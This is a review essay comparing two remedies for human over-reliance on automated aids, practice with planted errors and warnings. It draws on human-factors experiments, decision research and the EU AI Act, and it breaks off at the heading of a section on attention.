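# Whether practice with planted errors reduces over-reliance on automated systems more than warnings do

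## What over-reliance is, and the two remedies compared

An automated aid is a system that raises alarms, diagnoses faults or recommends actions while a person remains responsible for the decision. Examples include aircraft warning systems, prescribing software in hospitals and AI models that give advice. Over-reliance means depending on such an aid more than its accuracy warrants, and so failing to catch its errors. To reduce it, trainers can plant errors in people's practice with the aid, or warn them that it makes errors.

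Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, observed over-reliance among engineering students running a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. When a fault set off an alarm, an automated aid displayed a diagnosis, such as a leaking valve, and the student chose whether to accept it and start the matching repair. Students could check the diagnosis by clicking to see tank levels, flow meters and history graphs. After diagnosing 18 faults correctly over two hours, the aid got the nineteenth wrong. Of the 42 students who had an aid, 18 accepted the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 who had worked without one throughout, 13 identified the same fault correctly.

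The researchers had told the students with the aid that it was highly but not perfectly reliable, and had explicitly instructed them to check each diagnosis before starting a repair.

### The terms

The 18 students made a commission error, which means they followed wrong advice from the aid. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not report it. On the simulated spacecraft, an operator would make this error if the oxygen level fell, no alarm sounded, and he noticed nothing because he had come to treat the alarm as the only sign of trouble. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka counted omission errors among students flying a simulated aircraft. Of the six events that the monitoring aid failed to announce, students with the aid missed 2.44 on average, and students without an aid missed 0.18.

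Complacency is checking an aid less than the task requires. It can go a long time without causing an error. A student who opened none of the gauges during the first 18 faults would have been complacent but would still have had a perfect record. Some reductions in checking are harmless. Manzey and colleagues found that their students gradually stopped opening gauges that were useful but unnecessary, which seems efficient, while they went on opening more than 90 percent of the ones they needed. Judging whether someone is complacent therefore requires working out which checks each fault demands.

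Under-reliance, the opposite failure, is rejecting or ignoring the aid's output when it is correct. A student so shaken by the nineteenth fault that he overrode the next ten correct diagnoses would be under-relying. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, a review that much of the later literature builds on, give an example from outside the laboratory, in which paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

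Calibrated trust is trust that matches the aid's actual accuracy. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that the aid will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable to it. Trust that exceeds what the aid can do is overtrust, and trust that falls short is distrust. An operator whose trust is well calibrated can still miss the aid's errors. An aid that has been right 18 times out of 19 deserves a good deal of trust, but a student who trusted it exactly that much and had no gauges to look at would do best to accept every diagnosis, including the wrong one. To catch the wrong one, the student has to verify the output, which means checking it against independent information before acting on it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, therefore uses a stricter definition of appropriate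 reliance, which requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference.

Most of this vocabulary dates from the 1990s, when the examples came from aviation and process control. Mosier and Skitka introduced the term "automation bias" in 1996 for the habit of letting an aid's output replace one's own search for information. A year later, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished the misuse of automation (relying on it too much) from its disuse (relying on it too little). Writers on AI use the terms with little change. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* (2026) applies them to language models, and Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, sort accidents into the same two categories, omission and commission. Their cases include the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, when the software failed to distinguish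 a white trailer from a bright sky while the driver was watching a film.

### Trust, checking and errors are different measures

Researchers can test whether a remedy works by asking people how much they trust the aid, recording what they look at before they act, or counting how often they follow the aid when it is wrong. Researchers in the Berlin laboratory where Manzey works used all three measures. They hid a question about trust, answered on a ten-point scale, in a longer questionnaire. They logged every mouse click and compared the gauges each person opened with the two to four that person needed to check for a given fault. They also recorded who accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis.

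The three do not always move together. Lee and See warn that trust guides reliance without fully determining it, because time pressure, workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect it. Skitka's results support this. Her students thought that about 82 percent of their aid's directives were correct, when the true figure was 94 percent, and they knew that their gauges were always accurate. Yet they followed the aid on an average of 3.92 of the six occasions when it contradicted the gauges. She collected the estimates after the session, so errors the students had noticed may explain some of their low opinion of the aid, but the results still show that people can keep following an aid they underestimate.

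More surprisingly, people can also check an aid's answer and still miss that it is wrong. Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong nineteenth diagnosis, 11 had opened every gauge they needed to see that it was wrong. Students who caught the error spent longer on the gauges that contradicted the aid, while those who missed it spent about as long on each gauge as they had on any ordinary fault.

*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) describes a follow-up experiment by the same laboratory with 88 students. The researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a participant had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, then asked what the participant had seen. Of the eleven who had accepted it, six had not opened all the necessary gauges, four had opened them all but could not correctly report the readings, and one correctly reported the contradiction but gave no clear reason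 for following the aid anyway. Eleven people is a small number to base a classification on, and participants who could not recall a reading may still have taken it in. Still, the finding fits the view, developed in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), that attention is at the root of the problem.

These routes to the same error matter a great deal for the choice of remedy. An order to check might well help somebody who skips gauges, but it is hard to see how it would help somebody who already opens all of them and takes nothing in. Trust can also recover without a change in behaviour. In the same experiment, students who met an error early on regained their trust over some twenty correct diagnoses, while their checking stayed high. So a warning might lower trust ratings without changing how much people check, and a training session might increase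 checking without reducing errors. A claim that a remedy reduced over-reliance is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which of these measures changed.

The measures also differ in sensitivity. The first failure, meaning the first error a user meets after a run of correct output, happens only once per participant and so gives a single yes-or-no result, while checking can be measured numerically at every fault. A small experiment is therefore much more likely to detect a change in checking than a change in errors, although errors matter more to anyone running a control room.

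### What counts as a warning

A generic warning tells the operator that the aid can be wrong, but not when or how. Typically it reads something like "The aid is highly reliable but not perfect." A specific warning gives information about how often, where or in what way the aid errs, such as that it tends to mistake a blocked valve for a defective sensor. The operator can use a specific warning to decide which diagnoses to check again, whereas a generic one gives no reason to suspect any diagnosis more than the others.

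An instruction to verify differs from a warning because it prescribes an action and need not contain any information about the aid. Skitka separated these messages in a second experiment, on 144 students who worked alone or in pairs. She told everyone that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, which is a generic warning. She then told some participants that they could verify its directives, and others that they must. She told another group that they must verify and that people tend to over-rely on such aids, and she explained omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of all the participants also saw the word "Verify" on the screen with every directive. The lesson about over-reliance does not fit neatly under either kind of warning, because it mostly describes the weaknesses of the user, not those of the aid.

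Most experiments are less clear-cut. The Berlin students received both a generic warning and an instruction to verify, so their results cannot show what either would have done alone. The warning may still have helped, since every student with an aid received it and there might have been more than 18 commission errors without it.

### What counts as a planted error

A planted error is a mistake deliberately built into the aid's output for the user to encounter. The remedy is to include such errors in practice, before the person does the job for real. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) set the aid to not report two of the ten faults that trainees met while learning to use it. To make sure that trainees noticed both failures, the researchers also had them write down every fault and gave them feedback after each practice unit. A trainee who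 doesn't notice a planted error will think the aid was right yet again.

Organizations can also plant errors during live work by mixing false outputs with real ones. This might keep operators alert for longer than a training session would. But an operator may act on a false output, so someone has to be ready to withdraw it before it does damage. Operators who know about the scheme may also start to wonder whether a real alarm is a drill. Evidence that planted errors help in a classroom is not enough to decide whether to plant them in a working hospital.

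Finally, researchers plant some errors only to test people, not to teach them. Examples are the nineteenth diagnosis and the false and missing alerts in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), an experiment on software that warns prescribers about mistakes. Almost every study of over-reliance contains test errors, including studies of warnings, so a study that contains them is not necessarily evidence for practice with planted errors.

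### What a fair comparison needs

The experiment by Bahner and colleagues is a good model of the design, though it was small (24 participants, one of whom they excluded). They told both groups that the aid might fail and warned them to cross-check it. Both groups then practised for three 20-minute sessions and met ten faults. The aid caught all ten for one group and missed two for the other. Everyone then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled nine faults correctly, then failed without notice on the tenth.

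Because both groups received the same warning, any later difference between them reflects what the planted errors add to it. If one group had received only the warning and the other only the errors, the result would be harder to interpret, because trainers who plant errors will normally mention that the aid can fail. The design does not measure the effect of the warning itself, which would require a further group that practises with no warning.

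The groups need equal practice time because people who spend longer with a system understand it better, and that understanding alone could help them catch errors. Even with equal time, trainees whose aid misses a fault must find it themselves, so they get a little more practice at working by hand. One may count this extra practice as part of the remedy, but it makes it harder to tell whether an improvement came from the practice or from seeing the aid fail.

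The test has to come later, and participants must not be told that it will contain an error. People who know that an error is coming will look for it, so their vigilance is weak evidence of how they normally use the aid. The first test error is also the most informative, because once participants in the warned group discover it, they too have experienced a failure of the aid, and the two groups differ less.

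Studies need to measure how people treat correct advice, the requirement researchers most easily neglect. In the prescribing experiment, correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8 percent and incorrect ones raised them by 86.6 percent. A remedy that taught prescribers to ignore the software altogether would eliminate both the harm and the benefit, but it would look successful in a study that examined only incorrect alerts.

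*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses a pair of measures that expose this. Participants give their own answer, see the advice, and then give a final answer. The measures are:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases in which the person was at first wrong and the advice right, the share in which the person switched to the advice.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases in which the person was at first right and the advice wrong, the share in which the person held firm.

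Somebody who always follows the aid scores 1 for reliance on the aid and 0 for self-reliance, and somebody who always rejects it scores the reverse. In an invented example, over a month an operator is wrong and the aid right 20 times, and the operator is right and the aid wrong 4 times. Training raises his self-reliance from 0.5 to 0.9, so on average he avoids 1.6 more of the aid's errors. But it also lowers his reliance on the aid from 0.9 to 0.5, so on average he makes 8 more errors of his own.

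The first answer matters because, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out, a person who agrees with the advice may have already reached the same conclusion on his own. But asking for a first answer changes the task, since people who must commit themselves first have already done some of the checking. The Berlin experiments on the life-support system did not ask for one. Their nearest substitute is the group that worked without an aid, which made 13 correct diagnoses out of 14, so it is unlikely that the fault was simply too hard.

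An operator can also waste correct advice by accepting it only after a long and needless investigation, so studies should record the time from alarm to decision as well. Bahner and colleagues did not report that time or how often their participants rejected a correct diagnosis.

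## The case for practice with planted errors

The case for planted errors starts from the idea that people learn how much to check an automated aid from how often checking has helped them. When the aid is reliable, checking rarely helps, because the gauges nearly always agree with the aid's diagnosis. Someone who stops checking saves effort and usually comes to no harm, and it may be a long time before an error corrects the habit. A warning at the start does little to prevent this, since every correct output afterwards seems to contradict it. But one failure lowers trust more than one success raises it, so trainers can break the habit with little effort by having people encounter a failure in practice, where it does no damage.

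Manzey and colleagues cautiously support this view. They conclude that direct experience of failures "may provide an effective countermeasure" and suggest that designers of operator training take it into account. Some steps of the argument have much better support than others.

### The two feedback loops

Manzey and colleagues describe over-reliance as the product of two feedback loops. In one, the aid repeatedly gives valid advice, so the operator trusts it more and puts less effort into checking it. If nothing bad follows, the saved effort rewards him for checking less, and he cuts back further. The loop is stronger with a more reliable aid, because such an aid will seldom be wrong when he skips a check.

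In the other loop, a failure lowers trust and people start checking again. The researchers expected this loop to be much stronger, partly because Lee and Moray had found in 1992 that a single failure could considerably reduce operators' trust in a system. Trust recovered slowly in the experiment with 88 students, which fits this expectation, although the figure of about 20 correct diagnoses is rough because the last trust rating before the next failure came after 15. The imbalance matters a lot to the argument because if one failure only cancelled out one success, a single planted error would have very little effect after a dozen correct diagnoses.

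The loop that gradually reduces checking has weaker support. Trust did rise over the first 15 correct diagnoses among students who had not yet seen the aid fail. But if the loop works as described, a longer run of correct advice should also lead to more commission errors, and it did not. Six of 22 students accepted a wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did so after twenty. That difference could easily be due to chance, but it is the opposite of what the loop should produce. Manzey and colleagues point out that such effects normally develop over months and years, while their sessions lasted at most a couple of hours. This is a fair reply, but it means the experiment did not show the whole loop at work.

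### Learned carelessness

Manzey and colleagues compare the first loop to "learned carelessness", a psychological theory about why people drop safety precautions. Lüdtke, Osterloh and colleagues (2010) explain the mechanism in *Cognitive Modelling of Pilot Errors and Error Recovery in Flight Management Tasks*. A person follows a precaution several times, but no hazard appears, so the precaution proves unnecessary each time. The person then starts to leave it out, which saves time or effort, and the continued absence of harm reinforces the omission.

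Their example is a flight to Frankfurt on which a fuel pump malfunctions, so the crew must descend to about 10,000 feet and go no higher. The pilots enter the new route on a map display and send it to air traffic control, whose reply may contain further changes. The procedure requires them to check the reply before pressing a button marked "Engage". In this scenario the reply gives 11,000 feet, the standard altitude for that part of the approach. A pilot who had found every earlier reply unchanged might press the button without looking, and the aircraft would climb back above the limit.

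Lüdtke and colleagues wrote this scenario to provoke the error in a computer model of a pilot, which they planned to compare with human pilots later. They had some grounds for choosing the mechanism, since they had surveyed the literature and interviewed pilots and human-factors experts about which causes of error mattered most in modern cockpits. Lüdtke and Möbus (2005) had earlier applied the same idea to the autopilot of a Piper Cheyenne, a small turboprop aircraft, in *A Case Study for Using a Cognitive Model of Learned Carelessness*. Their program took the correct procedure, degraded it as a careless pilot might, and then searched exhaustively for the errors that the degraded version could cause. The theory's strength is that it is precise enough to program, but these models show what would follow if pilots learned carelessness in this way and are not evidence that pilots do.

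The theory also suggests that a user may become careless about one thing while staying careful about another. Manzey and colleagues measured trust as an attitude to the aid's diagnoses in general, but in the cockpit model a procedure consists of separate rules, and experience removes particular steps from it. A pilot could stop reading the altitude in each reply but still check the route. If over-reliance works this way, a planted error might restore only the check that would have caught it.

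### The arithmetic of unseen errors

Suppose that an aid is wrong once in every 100 outputs, and that its errors occur at random. The chance that any one output is correct is 0.99, so the chance that 50 in a row are correct is 0.99 multiplied by itself 50 times:

0.99^50 ≈ 0.605

If an aid fails 1 percent of the time, about 61 percent of users will see no error in their first 50 uses, so to them the aid will seem never to fail. Another 31 percent will see one error, so to them it will seem to fail 2 percent of the time, and the rest will see two or more. The average across all users is correct, but no single user will observe the true rate in those 50 uses.

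The problem gets worse as the aid improves:

| Error rate of the aid | Users who see no error in 50 uses | Uses needed before half of users have seen an error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 14 |
| 1% | 61% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 693 |

At an error rate of 1 percent, 95 percent of users will have met an error after about 300 uses each. A doctor who consults an aid ten times a day would reach 300 uses in six working weeks, but an operator whose plant has one fault a week would need nearly six years.

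These figures assume that users notice every error. If they notice only half, the share who notice no errors in 50 uses rises from 61 to 78 percent. How many they notice depends partly on whether errors become apparent afterwards. On the Berlin laboratory's simulated spacecraft, the alarm stayed red after a wrong repair, so a student who had accepted a bad diagnosis soon found out. Someone who accepts a wrong date in an AI model's summary may never find out, so in such work the people who check least will also have the best impression of the aid.

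Real errors are also unlikely to be spread at random. If an aid fails mainly on one rare type of fault, operators who never meet that fault will see even fewer errors than the table suggests, while a few operators will see many.

The same arithmetic explains how skipping checks can pay for most people even when it is a bad policy. Imagine that a check takes one minute and that an error which gets through costs three hours of work. At an error rate of 1 percent, each check saves 1.8 minutes on average, so checking is worthwhile. But 61 percent of the people who made all 50 checks would have spent 50 minutes and caught nothing. (If an error cost only half an hour, each check would save 0.3 minutes on average, and they would be right to stop.)

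Planted errors give trainees experience of the aid being wrong. A trainee who practises on ten faults, one with a planted error, and then uses the aid 50 times without meeting another error has seen one error in 60 uses. That is 1.7 percent, which is closer to the aid's true error rate than zero. More importantly, every trainee sees an error this way, whereas only 39 percent would have seen one by chance.

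The drawback is that practice makes the aid seem less reliable than it is. One error in ten is ten times the true rate in this example, and the two in ten that Bahner and colleagues used would be twenty times. Trainers could plant errors at the true rate, but then each trainee would need about 100 practice faults to see one error. Short practice has to exaggerate how often the aid fails, which may make trainees trust its correct advice less.

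### Described risks and experienced risks

Ordinary use fails to reveal the risk for the reasons above, but trainers might still be able to simply tell people about it. Decision researchers have studied a closely related question, and their findings only partly support the case for planted errors.

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, distinguish decisions based on a description of the risks, such as the leaflet in a box of medicine, from decisions based on experience. People deciding whether to cross a busy street or back up a hard drive usually have only past experience to go on. In experiments, description and experience systematically lead to different choices, although Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig point out in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* that both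 can in principle lead to the same knowledge and so to the same choices. People tend to overweight rare events they have read about, acting as if the events were more likely than they are, and to underweight rare events they have learned about from experience. Researchers call this difference the description-experience gap.

One such experiment closely resembles the choice facing the user of an aid. People choose repeatedly between a certain loss of 1 point and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20 points, which has the same average loss. At first, when they have only a description of the options, they tend to take the certain loss. After fewer than five rounds with feedback, they prefer the gamble. If the certain loss represents the effort of checking the aid's advice, and the gamble represents accepting it unchecked, they start by checking and soon stop.

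Taken at face value, this result seems to favor warnings over practice with planted errors. If people overweight the risks that others describe to them, then telling them "this aid is wrong once in 100 uses" should make them check, perhaps too much. A planted error is something they experience, and people give too little weight to rare events they experience.

A defender of planted errors can reply that the descriptions in these experiments include exact odds and losses. A generic warning includes neither, so there is little reason to expect people to overweight it. This reply works only against generic warnings, because a specific warning with a number looks much more like the descriptions that people do overweight.

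A better reply is that people at work get the description once but gain experience every day. In the experiment with the certain loss, the description stopped influencing people's choices within five rounds. A warned operator may well be vigilant at first but eventually check as little as one who was never warned.

However, this reply is also a problem for planted errors, because an operator who meets one in training will then see a long run of correct output too. Whether the planted error keeps its influence depends on why people underweight rare events, and researchers disagree about this. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, describe a proposal by Fox and Hadar that the cause is sampling error. People who see only a few outcomes often miss the rare one, just as 61 percent of users see no error in 50 uses. If this is the whole explanation,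 planted errors are the right remedy, since they put the rare event into everyone's sample. But Barron and Ursino hold that the underweighting goes "beyond sample error", in the words of their subtitle, and that people give too little weight even to rare events they have seen. If so, a single planted error may not be enough.

### Described and experienced reliability in phishing detection

Chen, Mishler and colleagues (2018), in *The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust*, tested the gap by having participants pick out phishing emails with the help of an imperfect detection system. Phishing emails are fraudulent messages that pose as trustworthy ones to obtain sensitive information. Over two experiments, the researchers varied the system's reliability, whether they told participants about it, whether they gave feedback, and how hard the emails were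 to judge. Chen, Proctor and Li (2016), in *Human Trust in Automation in a Phishing Context*, had used the same kind of task. They defined "description" as telling people the system's actual reliability and "experience" as giving them feedback on their choices. They measured trust by asking people and by recording whether they complied with the system's warnings.

In the 2018 experiments, feedback improved the calibration of trust on both subjective and objective measures, while describing the system's reliability raised only subjective trust. This is close to what defenders of planted errors would hope for, since only experience affected how people used the system. The description may have raised trust because people who are told accurately how often an aid errs also learn how often it is right, and may take this as a recommendation.

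A later experiment on the same kind of task, with 510 participants recruited online, supports the same conclusion. Each person classified 20 emails with help from a system that was right either 60 or 90 percent of the time. Feedback made their decisions more accurate, but a description of the system's reliability alone did not. When the less reliable system's errors were all missed phishing emails, people agreed with it too often, and feedback reduced this.

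Still, this feedback was quite different from a planted error. At those rates a participant would meet two or eight errors in 20 emails, so the errors were not rare, and Chen and colleagues say their finding extends the gap to common events. The feedback also came during the task, whereas a planted error comes only beforehand. And it told people about their own mistakes, so it may have taught them to recognise phishing as well as to judge the system. The experiments are good evidence that experience can change behaviour when a stated percentage does not, but they do not test whether one failure in training is enough.

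### What the argument predicts

The most direct prediction is that people who have met a planted error in practice will catch the first failure in real use more often than people who had the same warning and the same amount of practice without planted errors. They should also check more before that failure occurs. Lower trust ratings alone would not confirm the argument, because the practice is supposed to reduce people's mistakes by improving their checking.

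Planted errors should help most when the aid is very reliable. If an aid is wrong 10 percent of the time, more than 99 percent of users will encounter a real error within 50 uses, so a planted one adds little. A planted error should do no good, and may do some harm, if the trainee never discovers it.

The two accounts of the mechanism differ in how far the benefit should spread. If a planted error works by lowering trust in the aid as a whole, a trainee who has seen the aid miss a fault should also become more suspicious of its diagnoses. If it works by showing that one shortcut is dangerous, the trainee should change only that habit. Bahner and colleagues found the narrower effect in their small experiment.

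The students who met an early error kept checking even as their trust recovered. That is encouraging for the use of planted errors, though it suggests that they work through something other than lower trust. If trust drove checking, as the two loops imply, the benefit should fade after training, because correct outputs would resume, checks would again find nothing, and people would regain trust and check less.

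## The case for warnings

A warning takes very little staff time. Trainees in the study by Bahner and colleagues practised for an hour, so a hospital that copied the method for 5,000 staff would use 5,000 working hours, although staff would need some of that time anyway to learn the aid. A one-minute warning would use about 83 hours. A warning also reaches people who never attend a training session, such as a nurse covering a single shift. If a software update changes the errors an aid makes, the supplier can rewrite the warning the same day, whereas trainers would have to plant new errors and call everyone back.

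A warning can also state the true error rate, whereas a short practice session has to exaggerate it. Kahn and colleagues consider users' misunderstanding of a system's capabilities a significant contributor to harm, and they urge developers to invest in explaining those capabilities clearly.

These advantages apply to any warning, but what it can achieve depends heavily on what it says.

### Generic warnings

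A general warning that an automated aid can be wrong covers every error the aid could make. Trainers can plant only the errors they have thought of, and trainees who have seen the aid miss a fault may learn to look only for missed faults. Trainers also don't need to know how the aid fails to give a general warning, so they can give it from the first day a new aid is in use.

Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box! How to deal with automation bias in AI-based personnel selection*, included a group that received no warning, whereas the Berlin experiments warned everyone who had an aid. They asked 93 people, most of them psychology students, to imagine working in personnel. For each of two vacancies, participants had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants, using a dashboard that rated each one's suitability. Both times, the dashboard overrated two applicants who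 lacked an essential requirement and underrated another because it did not recognise an academic title. Participants could find these errors only by going past the opening page and reading about individual applicants.

One group read only a description of the dashboard. Another also read that AI had produced the ratings, that similar systems had been found to make errors, and that it was essential to check all relevant information before deciding. The remaining participants read the description and were reminded that European data protection law required them to verify the ratings, that the decision was theirs, and that they would have to explain it afterwards.

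The error warning increased some kinds of checking. For the first vacancy, warned participants opened an average of 15.2 pages of detail about applicants' education, abilities and personality, compared with 8.3 in the unwarned group. For the second, they spent 32 seconds on transcripts of applicants' conversations with a chatbot, compared with 15 seconds in the unwarned group. But only four of the 18 measures of checking rose reliably. The reminder of responsibility did not reliably change any of them, even though it also included an instruction to verify. This suggests that the mention of errors mattered more than the instruction to check.

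Neither instruction reliably improved the choices. Unwarned participants picked an average of 4.10 of the five suitable applicants for the first vacancy and 4.46 for the second, while those who had read the error warning picked 4.39 both times. The task was probably too easy to show much improvement. People who opened more pages of detail chose better applicants, so the extra checking might have improved choices in a harder task.

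The extra time on the transcripts is less encouraging, because the dashboard's errors could not be found there. For the second vacancy, it was the only reliable increase in checking. Such misdirected checking is a natural result of telling people that errors exist without telling them where to look. Warned participants also rated their own decisions more highly (4.26 versus 3.72 on a five-point scale), so a generic warning may make people more confident in their work without making it better.

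### Specific warnings

A specific warning can make checking much more efficient. Suppose an aid gets 10 of every 1,000 diagnoses wrong. Nine of the errors occur among the 100 cases in which it diagnoses a blocked valve, and one occurs among the other 900. An operator who knows only the overall error rate and checks 100 diagnoses at random will catch one error on average. If he has been warned about the blocked-valve diagnoses, he can check those 100 instead and catch nine.

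Suppose again that a check takes one minute and an undetected error wastes three hours. Checking a diagnosis of a blocked valve then saves about 15 minutes on average, while checking any other diagnosis takes about 50 seconds more than it saves. The operator therefore also learns which advice to accept unchecked, and this protects him against under-reliance. He could hardly learn this from one or two planted errors.

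Suppliers often know less than this and can give only an error rate. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias of an Automated Target Recognition System*, studied the effect of stating such a rate. They had 70 people, recruited at a Canadian university, search sonar images of the seafloor for mines. An aid drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine. Each participant used it at two settings, for 100 images each, and half of the images contained a mine. The aid was right on 83 percent of images at both settings, but it made different mistakes:

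| Setting | Mines found, out of 50 | False alarms, out of 50 images without a mine | Share of alarms that were false | Share of unmarked images that contained a mine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low false-alarm rate | 39 | 6 | 13% | 20% |
| High false-alarm rate | 45 | 12 | 21% | 12% |

The researchers told everyone that the aid was imperfect and showed them examples of its mistakes. They told only half of the participants which setting was in use and what its false-alarm rate was. The experiment therefore compares a specific warning with a generic one.

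To analyse the answers, the researchers separated how well people could tell the images apart (sensitivity) from how readily they reported a mine (response bias). If z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve, then:

sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

response bias = −0.5 × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A lower response bias means a person reports mines more readily. By these formulas, the aid's own sensitivity was about 2 at both settings, while its response bias fell from about 0.20 to −0.29 at the high false-alarm setting.

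When the aid became more willing to report mines, so did participants who did not know the rate. Their response bias fell from 1.12 to 1.01, although mines were no more common than before. Among those who knew the rate, response bias was 1.12 at one setting and 1.09 at the other, which is not a reliable difference. Knowing the rate seems to have kept people from copying the aid.

The information did not make participants reliably better at finding mines. The aid was not much help either. Participants were right on 81 or 82 percent of images with it, and on 84 percent when they worked without it later in the session. The informed group also trusted the aid more, as did people in the phishing experiments who were told how reliable the detection system was. Higher trust is welcome if people have been ignoring a good aid, but it is an odd goal for a remedy for over-reliance.

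The warning misstated the false alarm rate. Participants heard that the aid would raise a false alarm on 24 or 12 percent of trials, but those were the rates for images without a mine, and the rates across all trials were half as large. The warning also left participants to work out for themselves what the rate meant for the image in front of them. Knocton and colleagues suggest that future research look at telling users how likely an alarm is to be correct. The table shows why this could help. At the low setting, the aid is more likely to be wrong when it leaves an image unmarked than when it raises an alarm, and at the high setting the reverse is true. People who know only that the aid is right 83 percent of the time can't tell whether to check alarms or unmarked images more carefully.

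### Teaching people about over-reliance

A lesson about over-reliance requires no knowledge of the particular aid, and it should still be useful after an employer replaces that aid. It may also help people recognise the habit in themselves, which a list of the aid's faults would not do.

The best evidence for warnings comes from Skitka's second experiment, which compared three sets of instructions. Students steered a simulated aircraft with a joystick, keeping a symbol aligned with a moving target. They also had to press the right button whenever a gauge entered a red zone or the aircraft passed a point on a map. An automated aid announced these events and recommended a response. Over four flights, it failed to announce six events and recommended the wrong response six times.

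Of the 96 crews, half were individuals and half were pairs. Crews given the ordinary instructions, which said they could verify the aid's directives, followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong ones. Crews told they must verify the directives followed 3.31. Those who also had a lesson on over-reliance and the errors it causes followed 2.59, about a third fewer than crews with the ordinary instructions.

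Skitka reports that the crews who had the lesson did reliably better than both of the other groups, and that the order to verify had no reliable effect by itself. If the three groups were equal in size, the gap between the crews who had the lesson (2.59) and those given ordinary instructions (3.84) is about three standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. The gap between the crews who had the lesson and those given only the order (3.31) is about one and a half. Her full analysis took other factors into account and may have been more precise than this rough calculation. Still, it is clearer that the order and the lesson together reduced commission errors than that the lesson added much to the order.

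Crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, and these omission errors did not differ reliably between the groups. *Automation bias and errors* (2000), the published version of the experiment, also reports that the lesson reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

A likely reason is that a wrong directive appears on the screen, so the operator knows when to check. An unannounced event comes with no cue, so he can catch it only by watching the gauges constantly, even while steering. The lesson did advise monitoring the instruments without being prompted, but this is much harder to keep up than checking a message that has just appeared. Lessons about over-reliance therefore look more promising for aids that recommend actions than for alarms that people rely on to alert them to events.

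Skitka did not report how each group handled the correct directives. Some of the improvement could have come from a general reluctance to follow the aid, which would have made the crews reject some of its good advice too.

### Awareness in European law

The European Union's AI Act requires something close to this lesson. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, providers must supply high-risk AI systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to understand the systems' limitations and to "remain aware of the possible tendency" to over-rely on their output. Explaining the limitations calls for specific warnings, and Skitka tried to teach awareness of over-reliance.

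These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, postponed them. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The December 2027 date would presumably apply to a dashboard like the one in the personnel experiment.

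The amending law also relaxes a separate duty on organisations that provide or use AI, which previously had to ensure that their staff were sufficiently literate in AI and now need only take measures to support that literacy. One stated reason is the burden on smaller organisations. If lawmakers consider even general training too burdensome to guarantee, many users may get only a warning.

A duty to make people aware of something is hard to enforce. An inspector can confirm that a manual mentions over-reliance, but Article 14 sets no test of whether overseers catch errors. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, discusses this difficulty and argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address other causes of over-reliance, such as a system's design and the context of its use.

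### Knowing a warning and acting on it

The main objection to warnings is that people can understand and remember a warning and still follow the aid when it is wrong. In Skitka's earlier experiment, 37 of the 40 students who had an aid recalled that it was not completely reliable. Yet only one student avoided every commission error, and 23 percent followed all six wrong directives.

Reminders did not help either. In her second experiment, the crews who saw the word "Verify" next to every directive, correct or incorrect, made about as many errors as the others. Because the word was always there, it gave crews no reason to doubt one directive more than another.

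People's beliefs about an aid may still affect how much they rely on it. In the earlier experiment, students who thought a larger share of the aid's directives were wrong made fewer commission errors, with a correlation of −0.44. But catching errors may have raised their estimates, so the correlation does not show that a warning would have helped the other students.

A defender of warnings can reply that generic ones give people nothing in particular to do, whereas a specific one can name an action and when to take it: "When the aid diagnoses a blocked valve, read the flow meter." Naming an action is not enough, since an order to verify everything also does that, and by itself it achieved little. The action must also find errors often enough that people keep doing it. An operator who checks every diagnosis from the imaginary aid above finds one error per 100 checks, so he soon concludes that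 checking is a waste of time. If he checks only the diagnoses of blocked valves, he finds an error about once in every 11 checks, and each one gives him a reason to keep following the warning.

None of these experiments tested a warning of this kind. People in the mine-detection study received a rate and had to decide for themselves how to use it, and a stated percentage did not improve decisions in the phishing task either. Writing a specific warning also requires finding out where the aid fails. Nobody might know that yet if the aid is newly installed, and a generic warning may then be the only honest one.

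## The case that neither remedy reaches the cause

Warnings and planted errors both teach people that an aid can be wrong. Some researchers think people often know this already and over-rely on the aid largely because of how they divide their attention. On this view, correcting their beliefs about the aid does little. The students who accepted the aid's nineteenth diagnosis, which was wrong, on the Berlin laboratory's simulated spacecraft had heard that the aid was imperfect, and most of them opened every gauge they needed to catch the error.

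*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes remedies that improve people's understanding of a system from remedies that get them to consider the evidence for themselves. Warnings are meant to improve understanding. If attention is the cause, it makes more sense to change what people do with the evidence when they decide.

### The attention model

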